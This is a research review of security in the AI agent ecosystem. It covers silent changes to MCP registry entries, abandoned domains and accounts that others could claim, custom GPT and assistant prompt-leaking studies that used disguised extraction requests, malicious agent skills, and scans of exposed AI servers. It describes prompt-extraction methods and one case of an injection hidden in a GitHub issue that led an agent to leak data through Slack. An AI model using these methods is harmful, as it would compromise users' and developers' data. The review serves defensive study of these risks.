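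Kraishan calls a change silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes, and 40.6% of the servers made at least one such change. Most of these changes are less sinister than the term suggests. Any rewritten description counts, even one that corrects a typo, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs.

A moved endpoint is more serious. In 370 cases (4.2%), a server kept its name in the registry while its endpoint moved to a different host. Suppose the online shop connects its assistant to a ticket service that it found in the registry. If the service's entry later points to another host, software that looks up the address by name will send customers' complaints there, perhaps with an access token, and the protocol gives the shop no warning. A "rug pull", in which a harmless server turns hostile once people trust it, would look the same. Kraishan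 does not claim that any of the 370 moves was malicious and expects that most were routine changes of hosting. But neither the registry nor the software connecting to the server can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan recommends that the software store the original host and ask for consent again when it changes.

Among the 6,699 servers with several versions and available source code, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding in their code (95% interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. If 6% of servers without a silent change had such a finding, about 16% of servers with a silent change would have one.

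Kraishan measured silent changes and flaws at the same time, so the ratio does not show whether either leads to the other. Kraishan suggests a common cause, that careless developers tend to produce both. Server age and size could also explain the link. An older server has had more time to change its description, a larger one has more code in which the scanner can find flaws, and older and larger servers both had more high-severity findings in the census. The 2.96 ratio compares two groups without adjusting for age or size. Silent changes may still be a useful warning sign, because anyone can see them in the registry without reading the code.

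### An 89-day record of the same registry

A second study, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), suggests the registry is more stable. Bharti, who runs a scanner that reads registry descriptions, reconstructed 120 snapshots of the official registry between 30 April and 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers. Of the servers with enough snapshots, 75.2% never changed their entry, and the 5% that changed theirs most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

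Kraishan's 51.1% and the 24.8% in Bharti's record conflict less than they seem to, because they have different bases. Kraishan's figure leaves out every server with a single version. The 4,547 servers that changed are 21% of all 21,643, which is close to Bharti's figure. The match is partly luck, since Kraishan covered a longer period and Bharti counted a change in any field.

Bharti also measured how quickly a check goes out of date. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the servers present at the start changed something in their entry, and 3.3% changed the description. Many of the daily changes came from the same servers changing repeatedly. On a typical day 1.47% of entries changed, so if every server were equally likely to change each day, about 36% would have changed within 30 days (1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰).

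MCP servers change most when they are new. Among those that Bharti could follow for at least ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A company that installs a server some months old therefore faces much less change than Kraishan's result suggests. Among servers that changed at all, Kraishan found a median time to the first change of zero days, and concludes that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. But that interval seems to run from the first release, which developers often correct within hours.

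Bharti tested rechecking only the servers that change most often. Ranking servers by their past changes and rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed later. Few servers had changed their descriptions before, so the ranking was based on little data, and it couldn't include servers that hadn't yet joined the registry. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its text changes and rechecking the whole registry at regular intervals. Doing this weekly would take about 2,700 checks a day.

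Neither study could observe what a server's tools do. The registry limits descriptions to 100 characters and stores no tool definitions, so a developer can add capabilities to a tool without changing the server's entry. The majority of servers that Bharti found to be stable may therefore include some whose behaviour has changed.

Customers can protect themselves somewhat by pinning, which means telling their software to keep using one version of a server. But a pinned server may still fetch the newest versions of the libraries it depends on. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that this happened silently in tests by the security company Corelight.

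### Abandoned addresses and personal machines

A server can also become dangerous when its owner abandons it. OX Security, which sells security software, examined where listed servers run. It published the results in *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), an article by one of its researchers that advertises the company's report and webinar. OX started with 15,465 entries and found only 5,095 different hostnames, about one for every three entries. Hosting platforms that run many servers under one hostname probably explain part of the difference, and servers that run only on the user's computer, which have no public hostname, may explain more of it.

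Of the 5,095 hostnames, 2.3% (about 117) no longer led to a server. Six belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would take over the server's established name and receive requests from every agent still set up to use it. Another 0.45% (about 23) went through tunnelling services that connect a personal computer to the internet, so these public servers were probably running in people's homes.

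These numbers are small, but the headline of OX's full report, "15,465 MCP Servers, 0 Governance", makes them sound larger. OX also counts the 15.6% of hostnames outside the United States as a concern. That may matter to a company with rules about where its data can go, but location isn't a flaw, and a European customer might prefer a server in Europe. Accounts of the sample also differ. OX's article mentions five registries, while *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) names three.

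Li and Gao had found a similar weakness a year earlier, in GitHub accounts instead of domains. Most registries in their study store only a link to the code. Among 1,379 dead links, 212 led to deleted accounts whose names anybody could register again. The new owner could then put a hostile server at the address the registry still listed. In another 304 cases, the developer had renamed the account, and GitHub forwarded visitors from the old name only until somebody else claimed it. All 516 listings were open to hijacking, but Li and Gao did not hijack any, and their count doesn't establish that attackers have.

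Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, describes coding agents that install retired servers because the servers appear in their training data, even though nobody is fixing the servers' serious flaws.

### Why the counts differ

Published totals for MCP servers range from under 2,000 to over 100,000, mostly because researchers counted different things.

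| Study | What it counted | When | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Open-source repositories | First half of 2025 | 1,899 |
| Li and Gao | Entries on six registries | June–July 2025 | 67,057 |
| Chen and colleagues | Servers from many sources, before removing duplicates | By July 2026 | 113,927 |
| Chen and colleagues | The same servers, after removing duplicates | By July 2026 | 64,611 |
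| Bharti | Entries on the official registry | 28 July 2026 | 18,966 |
| Kraishan | Entries on the official registry | August 2026 | 21,643 |
| Afsar | Entries on the official registry | 22 August 2026 | 24,135 |
| The Hacker News (OX Security) | Hostnames behind 15,465 entries | By September 2026 | 5,095 |

The three counts of the official registry are consistent with steady growth. Afsar found 16,548 servers on 14 July and 24,135 on 22 August, a gain of about 195 a day. At that pace, the registry would have held about 19,300 on 28 July, close to Bharti's figure, and would have reached Kraishan's 21,643 around 9 August. Two careful counts made a few weeks apart can therefore differ by thousands.

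Li and Gao counted three times as many servers a year earlier, which growth can't explain. They added up six lists, one with more than 20,000 entries, and a server can appear on several. Chen and colleagues discarded 43% of their collection as duplicates. Hasan and colleagues have the smallest count because they chose a narrow sample to study code quality, not to count every server. They took 343 servers from MCP's official collection and found another 1,556 on GitHub. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a November study, also used a sample, testing a new scanner on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools.

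Some listings may not be MCP servers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classes 21.9% of the projects it collected as inactive for more than a year. The study appeared in September 2025, ten months after Anthropic introduced MCP, so those projects would have been last updated before the protocol was introduced. Either the dates are wrong or those listings pointed to other software. According to Kraishan, the same study classed more than half of the listings on six marketplaces as invalid or of little value.

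Many genuine servers don't work either. Afsar took a random sample of 400 from the 7,258 servers on the official registry that users install from npm (a public library of JavaScript packages) and run on their own computers, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying passwords. Only 195 (48.8%) answered correctly, 150 (37.5%) failed to start or respond, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable. Some of the servers that failed might have worked on a second attempt. Chen and colleagues, who had AI agents repair broken servers, got 37,288 of their 64,611 running, or 58%.

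Studies that pick well-known servers miss this. In a hand-picked set of 24, two thirds started in the same test. The choice of servers also affects how careful their developers appear. MCP lets developers mark whether a tool only reads data or might destroy something, so that an agent knows before calling it. In the random draw, 58.8% of tools had no such marks, compared with 41.5% in the hand-picked set.

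Even an accurate count of listings is a poor measure of exposure, because a server that no longer works and one that runs inside thousands of firms each count as one entry.

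## What have studies of plugins, custom assistants and agent skills found?

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023 and custom GPTs that November, before the Model Context Protocol existed. Anthropic added agent skills to its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025. Over that time, add-on code moved from the developer's server to the user's computer, and no single company now reviews what users install.

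| Add-on | What its author supplies | Where its code runs | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugin | A description and a web service that ChatGPT can call | The developer's server | OpenAI, before listing it |
| Custom GPT | Instructions, files and optional calls to outside services | OpenAI's servers and those of the outside services | OpenAI, which doesn't verify the outside services |
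| Agent skill | Instructions and optional scripts | Wherever the agent runs, often the user's computer | Depends on the marketplace, often only automatic scanners |

### ChatGPT plugins

ChatGPT chose when to call a plugin based on its description, then sent the plugin's server whatever data the user's request seemed to need. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) examined the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023 and a few later ones. They read each plugin's description and interface, and tested the suspicious ones in ChatGPT.

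Iqbal and colleagues found 27 plugins with features that could help someone take over a user's account on another service, 35 that could collect too much data, and 37 that could manipulate users. ChatSSHPlug, for example, managed users' servers and asked for their passwords or private keys. Iqbal and colleagues did not claim that any developer meant harm. Their counts measure exposure and do not separate badly designed plugins from hostile ones.

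OpenAI required plugins to use encrypted connections and to ask for confirmation before changing a user's data, and it said it would remove plugins that changed after review. Iqbal and colleagues called the review process "frail". The store listed two plugins twice each, with identical code but different developers, so a user could easily have sent data to the wrong one. OpenAI replied that the findings did not pose a security risk to its platform, but it did not address the risk to the plugins' users, who would have suffered most of the harm.

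### Custom GPTs and their hidden instructions

OpenAI later moved the plugins' functions into custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up by writing instructions, uploading files and adding "actions" that call outside services. People have created more than 3 million of them. Builders usually want to keep the instructions private, because a competitor could use them to copy the product.

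Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, tested how well GPTs keep their instructions secret. They divided a list of 100,000 GPTs into three bands by number of conversations and drew 10,000 at random from the bands. They first asked each GPT directly for its instructions. If that failed, they disguised the request, for example as a spell check or a translation. They counted an attempt as successful if the reply contained the sentence that OpenAI puts at the start of every GPT's instructions.

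Direct requests extracted the instructions of 9,515 of the 10,000 GPTs, and disguised requests extracted those of another 378. The total is 98.9%, though the published figure is 98.8%. The researchers reconstructed the instructions of 54 of the remaining 107 through longer conversations. Their test could count a partial copy as a success, so they extracted the instructions of 500 GPTs three times each. In about four cases out of five, the copies were more than 90% alike. The banded sample overrepresents heavily used GPTs compared with the store, but so few extractions failed that a different weighting would hardly change the result.

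About a fifth of the GPTs (2,157) had instructions that included a statement telling the model to keep them secret. Of these GPTs, 77.5% still revealed their instructions when asked directly. The published counts imply that every GPT without such a statement did too, so the statement helps a little.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, ran a similar test on six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and platforms from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose 200 assistants on each, varying in popularity, function and category, and sent every hostile query ten times. Where possible, they asked the developer to confirm that the output was genuine. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies agreed in meaning and two researchers independently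 accepted it.

By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 assistants (88.7%) leaked their instructions. The rate ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across the platforms, which the researchers anonymised. About 52% of the leaking assistants had instructions against disclosure. That figure can't show how much such instructions help without the same percentage for the 136 assistants that didn't leak.

Leaks were common, but few exposed sensitive information. All of them revealed how the assistant was meant to behave, which makes the assistant easy to copy. 4.7% revealed material from private documents, 2.9% personal details of the developer, and 1.6% (about 17 assistants) secrets such as access keys. One popular travel planner had a key for a mapping service in its instructions, so anyone who extracted them could use the service at the developer's expense. The key should have been in the application's code,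 where the model couldn't repeat it. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, and the other four companies gave no rating.

The outside services matter more to users than the instructions do. In the test by Wei and colleagues, 738 (47%) of the 1,568 GPTs that used such services passed on the user's queries, which may contain anything the user has typed. Only eight collected personal details they clearly didn't need, such as an email address for a horoscope. OpenAI warns users that it doesn't independently check these services' privacy and security practices.

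### What an agent skill can do

Each skill folder contains a file named SKILL.md, which holds a short header and the instructions. The open standard, Agent Skills' *Specification*, also allows scripts and reference documents in the folder. At startup the agent reads only each skill's name and description. It loads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and noted that it leaves a lot undefined.

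A hostile plugin ran on its developer's server and received only what ChatGPT sent it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that a skill's scripts run with the privileges of the person using the agent. They found a skill that was described as doing arithmetic but whose script gave a stranger control of the machine.

A skill can also run commands before the model reads it. According to Anthropic, a skill for Claude Code may contain marked commands that the application runs first, replacing each with its output. For example, a skill that summarises code changes can use this feature to fetch the latest changes. The model sees the output but not the command, so it cannot refuse a harmful one. Companies can switch the feature off for skills from most sources.

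Marketplaces differ in how they review skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Skills in the Wild* that skillsmp.com and skills.rest collect skills from public code repositories and require no security review. According to *Context Matters*, by Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), Skills.sh lists a skill when somebody installs it with the site's own tool and usage reporting is on. They describe ClawHub, which serves the OpenClaw agent, as reviewing what developers upload, but Pandey and colleagues found no mention of a mandatory review before publication in ClawHub's documentation.

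Marketplaces that only link to GitHub have the same problem with abandoned accounts as MCP registries. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills in seven repositories that a stranger could have taken over. Most had few users, but one had 2,032 downloads.

### How many agent skills are there?

Liu, Wang and colleagues found 15,082 skills on skillsmp.com in December 2025. A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues found 73,193 there, almost five times as many. Both teams searched the site using alphabetical search terms, and both counts include duplicates.

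The rise may overstate how quickly people were writing skills, because the site also grows when it indexes existing repositories. The other marketplace in both studies, skills.rest, shrank from 27,365 skills to 25,187 over the same month. Together, the two sites grew from 42,447 skills to 98,380.

By March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues had collected 238,180 skills from ClawHub, Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub, not counting identical copies. This total isn't comparable with the 73,193 from January, so it doesn't show that the number of skills more than tripled. The newer collection excludes skillsmp.com and includes skills that no marketplace listed. GitHub added 91,583 that the three marketplaces hadn't supplied. The total also gives a skill that one developer wrote for personal use and never advertised the same weight as one with thousands of users.

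### How many skills are malicious?

Published rates depend mostly on how much evidence a study requires before it calls a skill malicious.

Liu, Wang and colleagues scanned 31,132 skills for risky patterns in their code and instructions. They found at least one such pattern in 26.1% of the skills, and 5.2% had a pattern severe enough to suggest malicious intent. Liu, Chen and colleagues required much more evidence before counting a skill as malicious. They scanned 98,380 skills and ran the 4,287 suspects in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait. Two researchers then examined by hand each of the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously, and confirmed that 157 were malicious. More than half of those came from a single attacker who imitated well-known brands. The marketplaces removed all 157.

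| Study | Skills | Evidence required | Share called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | A high-severity pattern in the files | 5.2% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Suspicious behaviour when run, confirmed by hand | 0.16% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | A model's threat score of at least 0.5 | 5.4% |

The first two rows describe the same two marketplaces a month apart, yet their rates differ more than 30-fold. The 0.16% is probably too low, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and the researchers never ran the skills that passed the first scan. The 5.2% probably includes many skills that are badly coded but not malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, falls in between, with 49 (1.9%) judged likely to be malicious.

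Scanners don't agree on which skills to flag either. Holzbauer and colleagues ran five of them on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of these skills, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five. Many alerts occurred because the scanners read a skill without the project around it. For example, a script that opens network connections looks less suspicious inside a networking tool.

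To correct for this, the researchers took 2,887 skills that two scanners had flagged and had a model compare each with the rest of its GitHub project. Only 15, or 0.52% of the flagged skills, still seemed suspicious. This check could miss a hostile skill if an attacker built a convincing project around it. Two people checked 18 of the projects and considered all of them harmless, but a sample that small could contain no hostile projects even if 15% of the whole group were hostile.

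### Malicious and over-capable skills

A scanner that looks for malicious skills will miss a legitimate one that attackers could use to do serious damage. Suppose the online shop's staff use a coding agent with a skill that reads sales reports, fetches an access key and uploads the reports to an accounting service. If someone plants an instruction in a report, the agent already has a way to send files out. A marketplace can delete a malicious skill, but the shop would want to keep this one and limit where it can send data.

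Pandey and colleagues measured malice and capability separately. They scanned 3,947 listings from skillsmp.com and 2,362 from ClawHub between 28 July and 25 August 2026. A language model read every file in each listing and noted what the skill could do. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, whether or not they looked suspicious. In most cases, a model from another vendor judged the record of the run.

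| Capability | Share of listings with evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Using passwords or keys | 13% |

Seven in ten listings had at least one elevated capability, and about one in twenty (338) received a threat verdict. Roughly a third of the listings with any sign of a threat contained tools for attacking computer systems, which security testers also use. If a marketplace allows such tools, a considerably smaller share of its listings counts as malicious.

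The 50% figure means that half of all skills contain instructions or scripts for using a shell, if the agent has one. Installing a skill gives the agent no access it didn't have before. For an agent that can already run any command, the skill adds a stranger's text and code to what it might run. Combinations of capabilities are more informative. Pandey and colleagues found 397 listings that could both use credentials and send data out, and 628 with all three parts of the lethal trifecta. They suggest that marketplaces review those groups by hand, which seems practical at that size.

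The sandbox runs add little to this. They recorded shell use in 518 listings, far below half, but that number may reflect how the researchers collected the data, because it matches both the number of listings with recorded environment reads and the number whose files a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had analysed. In a smaller group, the agent also ran without the skill and still used a shell every time.

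The percentages describe only this sample, and a random draw from either marketplace could give quite different ones. Pandey and colleagues selected listings by popularity band and excluded both the most popular skills and those that nobody used. One publisher also accounts for 266 of the listings.

The threat verdicts are the weakest part. People had begun to check the flagged listings, but Pandey and colleagues don't report what share of the verdicts were correct. If half of the 338 verdicts are right, 2.7% of the listings are malicious, and if one in ten is right, only 0.5% are. The lower figure is plausible, because hand checks of the MCP registry found that as few as 17% of flags were correct for one type of flaw. Pandey and colleagues note that the 5.4% of listings they flagged is close to the 5.2% in the earlier scan, but call this weak evidence. Both methods depend heavily on reading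 files, so they may raise the same false alarms.

There is better evidence that the scan seldom misses a malicious skill. Reviewers read in full 140 randomly chosen listings that the scan had rated harmless and found no missed threat, which puts the miss rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. Outsiders can't repeat the scoring, though, because the prompts and scoring rules are secret. Metano Labs, which built the scanner, employs three of the five researchers.

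### Why declaring a tool removes a prompt

A skill's header can include a field called "allowed-tools", which lists tools that the agent may use without asking. Despite its name, the field doesn't limit the agent to those tools, whereas a phone app can't use the camera unless it has requested access.

If a skill for saving code changes lists three Git commands, Claude Code will run them without asking while the skill is active, according to Anthropic's documentation. Every other tool remains available, and the user's settings determine whether Claude Code must ask before using it. To forbid a tool, the user has to add a rule to those settings. If the skill came with a downloaded project, its list takes effect once the user agrees to trust the project's folder, so one click can approve tools the user doesn't know about.

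Few skill authors declare tools in the header. Pandey and colleagues could read the headers of 6,061 listings, and 770 of them (12.7%) declared any tools. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) reports similar shares of 14.95% for marketplace skills and 12.47% for skills that developers keep for their own use.

Only 166 of the 770 lists matched what the skill could do. Another 300 left something out, 147 included something unnecessary, and 157 did both. In total, 457 (59%) understated the skill's capabilities and 304 (39%) overstated them. Authors most often left out shell commands and network access, and the most common unnecessary entry was file reading. The comparison omits passwords and keys because the field has no way to declare them.

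Leaving a tool off the list, as in the 59%, is the cautious choice for an author, because the agent may then have to ask before using it. The omission is a problem mainly for a marketplace or buyer who treats the list as a summary of what the skill can do. Users have more reason to worry about the 39%, where the list lets the agent use, without asking, tools that the skill doesn't need.

Enforcing the list of tools would help, but it wouldn't stop every attack on an honest skill. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a test in which an instruction hidden in a GitHub bug report stayed in an agent's conversation history and later took effect. The attack needed only the agent's existing permissions to read that history and send Slack messages. The user had never approved sending the retrieved information to a recipient chosen by the attacker, but a list of tools can't express that restriction.

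## How many AI services can be reached from the open internet?

Unlike a registry count, an internet scan covers only services that are running and respond to requests from unknown computers. Censys, which sells internet scan data, found AI-related software at 267,915 addresses in July 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). Counts of MCP servers alone range from 640 to more than 21,000, mostly because researchers searched in different ways.

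### How an internet scan works

Suppose the online shop's developer puts an MCP server for the ticket system on a rented cloud machine and forgets to require a login. A scanner starts looking for it by probing addresses. IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and a fast scanner can try one port on all of them in under an hour. The newer system, IPv6, has far too many addresses to try them all. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) searched for devices at the edges of IPv6 networks and confirmed one open model server.

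An IP address alone may not be enough to reach a service, because several services can share a machine and answer only requests that include the right hostname. That was true of 4,823 (38.5%) of the 12,520 services in Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a spring 2026 study. MCP servers don't use a fixed port either, so researchers also collect hostnames from registries, code-sharing sites and public logs of security certificates.

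The scanner then tries to identify each service from its replies. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, normally uses port 11434 and replies with a message that Ollama is running. vLLM, a similar program, may return only a "Not Found" message, which many unrelated programs also send. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security company Bitsight looked for MCP servers at the usual paths, such as /mcp and /sse, and found about 1,000 that required no authorisation. That search would have missed servers at unusual paths.

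The scanner confirms a match by sending MCP's opening message and checking that the reply follows the protocol. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 28,715 candidates from two search engines for internet-connected devices, and 7,973 (28%) passed. Two researchers checked 100 of those by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server. False positives are therefore rare, but the check doesn't measure how many real servers were offline or blocking the scanner.

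The scanner then tests for a login by asking for the list of tools without credentials. A server may show the list to anyone but still demand a token before it runs a tool. Other servers require a login but accept a key that anyone could guess. LiteLLM gateways, for example, pass requests from applications to models. The security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 of them accepted the example administrator key "sk-1234", according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). A scan that recorded only whether a gateway asked for a key would have counted all 294 as protected.

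Finally, the researchers remove duplicates and decoys. Censys found 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses, with 177 of them on a single address. About 43% had the same set of tools as at least one other service, including 319 regional copies of the Civic Agent Network. An attacker could try all 319, but they may have one owner who could fix them together. Zhou and colleagues counted each combination of address and port once. When they later examined 1,118 of their servers closely, they discarded 387 (35%) as redundant, so their total of 7,973 probably contains many duplicates too.

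Decoys are harder to remove because security researchers build them to pass all these tests. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 that imitate badly configured LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers. Censys found a server named "prod-corp-mcp-server" that appeared to give away API keys, and concluded it was most likely a decoy or a test.

The law limits how thoroughly anyone can check what a scan finds. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act prohibit unauthorised access to computers, but it is often unclear what the owner of a server without a password has authorised. Censys read the lists of tools but didn't call any of them, so it can't tell whether a tool named shell_exec really runs commands.

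In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) went further by testing strangers' live servers for flaws. In one test, Padilla sent a harmless SQL injection and stopped once the size of the reply showed it had worked. Padilla also limited the number of simultaneous connections, skipped tests that could crash a server, tried no passwords, and gave maintainers 90 days before publishing details. These precautions reduce the harm, but they don't settle whether the owners had authorised the tests. Wiz's test raises a similar question, since trying a key amounts to trying to log in.

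### Why 21,000 detectable servers became 640

*Exposed by Design*, a one-person study by Padilla from July 2026, reports more than 21,000 MCP servers detectable on the internet, 640 confirmed production servers and 414 audited ones. The first figure comes from a search of Censys's data in May. The other two come from a separate list of candidates that Padilla built from eleven sources, taking at most 500 results per query from Censys, so the three figures are not successive stages of one filter. The list never exceeded 4,110 web addresses in one run, and some of those were homepages of software packages.

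Four runs confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers, or 640 after removing repeats. Most of the other 20,000 or so were unconfirmed because Padilla never contacted them.

Censys began collecting MCP data on 24 April 2026 and had found 12,520 services by 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. The 68% rise in those eight days is more likely to reflect the new scanner finding existing servers than new servers appearing. An earlier search by the security company Knostic had found 1,862 servers.

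Calling the 640 servers "production" is generous, because a server counted as confirmed if it completed MCP's opening exchange, which a student's experiment could also do. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of servers without a login and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses.

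In an audit of the 414 servers, Padilla verified 68 vulnerabilities by hand and reported them to the maintainers. By the time of writing, 19 were public. A server can have more than one vulnerability, so the count doesn't establish what share of servers is vulnerable.

The evidence for some of the flaws is also weaker than it looks. When Padilla asked one server to fetch an internal address where Amazon's cloud keeps credentials, the server took 11.9 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds for other requests. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the credentials. But that address normally responds within milliseconds, so the delay could equally mean that the connection failed.

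### Does lacking OAuth mean lacking a login?

Of the 414 audited servers, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, the standard behind most consent screens. A server without OAuth can still require a fixed token or an API key. Padilla counted servers with no login at all in only one run and found that 106 of 464 (22.8%) let anyone call their tools. Some fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess, so the share open in practice was probably higher. Padilla's discussion calls 91.8% the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but the study's own count contradicts this.

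Padilla's selection method also raised the 91.8% figure. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it replied successfully to a request without credentials, and left servers that returned a login error out of the testing. A server that enforces OAuth from the first message would return that error, so the study excluded many of the servers that would have lowered the figure. Knostic's result may have a similar bias, since all 119 servers it checked by hand listed their tools without a login.

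Zhou and colleagues kept the servers that asked for credentials, which makes their estimate the most useful of the three.

| Login required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

By this count, about 70% of live MCP servers lack OAuth, but only about 41% have no login at all. The 41% figure may be too high for MCP servers in general, because well-protected servers expose less information and are harder for a search engine to recognise.

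The 41% is also much higher than Kraishan's estimate that 6.8% of registry servers have code that would leave them open to the network. But the registry includes servers that run only on a user's computer, while Zhou and colleagues counted only servers that had already answered over the internet.

OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common type, found in 96.6% of the servers, involved a feature that lets new programs register with the login system automatically. The team could test only these 119 from start to finish, 5% of the servers with OAuth, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

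### What the open servers can do

An open server that runs commands matters much more than one that reports the weather. In the Censys data, 1,056 of the 12,520 services (8.4%) had tools for querying databases, and 687 (5.5%) offered some control over a system, such as running commands or managing processes. About 90 had a tool with an explicit name like run_command. Censys sorted the services by the names of their tools, so it may have missed dangerous tools whose names don't make their function clear.

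Rapid7, another security company, measured exposure without scanning addresses. It searched for active code repositories that use MCP, discarded those that wouldn't run, and read their tool definitions. Running arbitrary code was the least common capability. Rapid7's summary gives no counts, but the result fits the low share in the Censys data.

Rapid7 considers most of the servers low-risk individually and is more worried about combinations of tools, such as one that fetches web pages and one that writes files. A scan that examines each server separately can't detect a combination created when a customer connects two servers to the same assistant.

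Padilla's *Exposed by Design* reports more alarming results, with 687 tools for running shell commands across 640 servers, none requiring a login. But Censys had found the same number of system-control services, among 12,520 services, three months earlier. The match could be a coincidence, but it is suspicious enough that Padilla's figure shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### How long the services stay online

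Between 21 and 24 July, 193 of the 464 servers Padilla had confirmed (41.6%) disappeared. Many run on platforms where developers start a server for a test and shut it down soon afterwards.

When servers stay online only briefly, a count is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers. Suppose 1,000 servers stay online for a 30-day month, while another 1,000 last three days each and are then replaced by new ones. A scan on any one day would find 2,000 servers, but 1,000 + 10 × 1,000 = 11,000 different servers would have been online over the month. Padilla's 640 is a total over several days, and no single run found more than 464.

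Some of the apparent turnover may come from the scanner. The last run found only 25 new servers, even though the list of candidates had grown. If new servers were constantly replacing old ones, it should have found nearly as many as had disappeared. Either the population shrank sharply in three days or the last run missed servers that were still online. The 41.6% loss is also too high to be a steady rate, because losing that share every three days would leave only about two of the 464 servers after a month.

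The most dangerous servers lasted longer. Of the 41 that Padilla rated critical, 9 (22%) were missing from the last run. A forgotten server won't necessarily go offline soon by itself.

### Model servers and other AI software

People who run a model on their own hardware often use Ollama. By default it accepts connections only from the same computer, and its local interface requires no login. If the owner opens this interface to the internet, anyone can use the models, add new ones or copy them.

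Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). Germany had the most (1,306), followed by China (1,130) and the United States (1,097). On 4,209 of the servers (54.8%), the list of models contained signs that an outsider had accessed the server. For example, 3,091 had entries with names such as "zzvitals-beacon" or "verif_sys", and 1,817 had models loaded from a bare IP address.

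These traces are stronger evidence than an open port because they suggest that somebody has already changed the server. They don't prove that the person meant harm, and an owner could have loaded some of the models. But the true share of servers with uninvited users could be higher, because an outsider who only used an existing model would leave nothing in the list.

Other counts of Ollama servers vary widely. The newsletter insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, reports about 25,000 in April 2026, based on a query of the search engine Shodan. The security company Intruder found more than 5,200, of which 1,652 had no login. It also found more than 12,000 servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, but only 24 of those had no login. A count of reachable AI services can therefore include thousands that require a login.

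*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a widely cited finding from September 2026 by researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software. They found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which 2%, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate. With such a gate, the web server refuses a request until it receives credentials. Many applications instead send an ordinary web page with a login form. A test for the gate alone would mark those applications as unprotected, so the other 98% are not necessarily open.

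The much larger Censys total of 267,915 addresses covers 44 products, and its size depends largely on which products are included. The workflow program n8n accounts for 113,926 of them, or 43%. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical*, notes that n8n began as a general automation tool and is now marketed for AI. Some of its users may not have connected a model. About three quarters of the n8n servers with a readable version number were running a release with a known critical flaw, although some of those flaws can be exploited only under particular settings.

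The Censys total rose by 63% in nine months, from 164,088 in October 2025. OpenClaw, a new self-hosted agent, accounts for about half of the rise. It first shipped with a control panel in January 2026. Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 on 7 April. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) puts the number at just over 54,000, apparently for July, which would be more than a third lower than in April. Without those 54,000, the Censys total would have grown by about 30%, assuming few of the addresses also ran another product on the list.

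| Source of the count | When | What it counted | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | MCP services that answered without a login | 12,520 |
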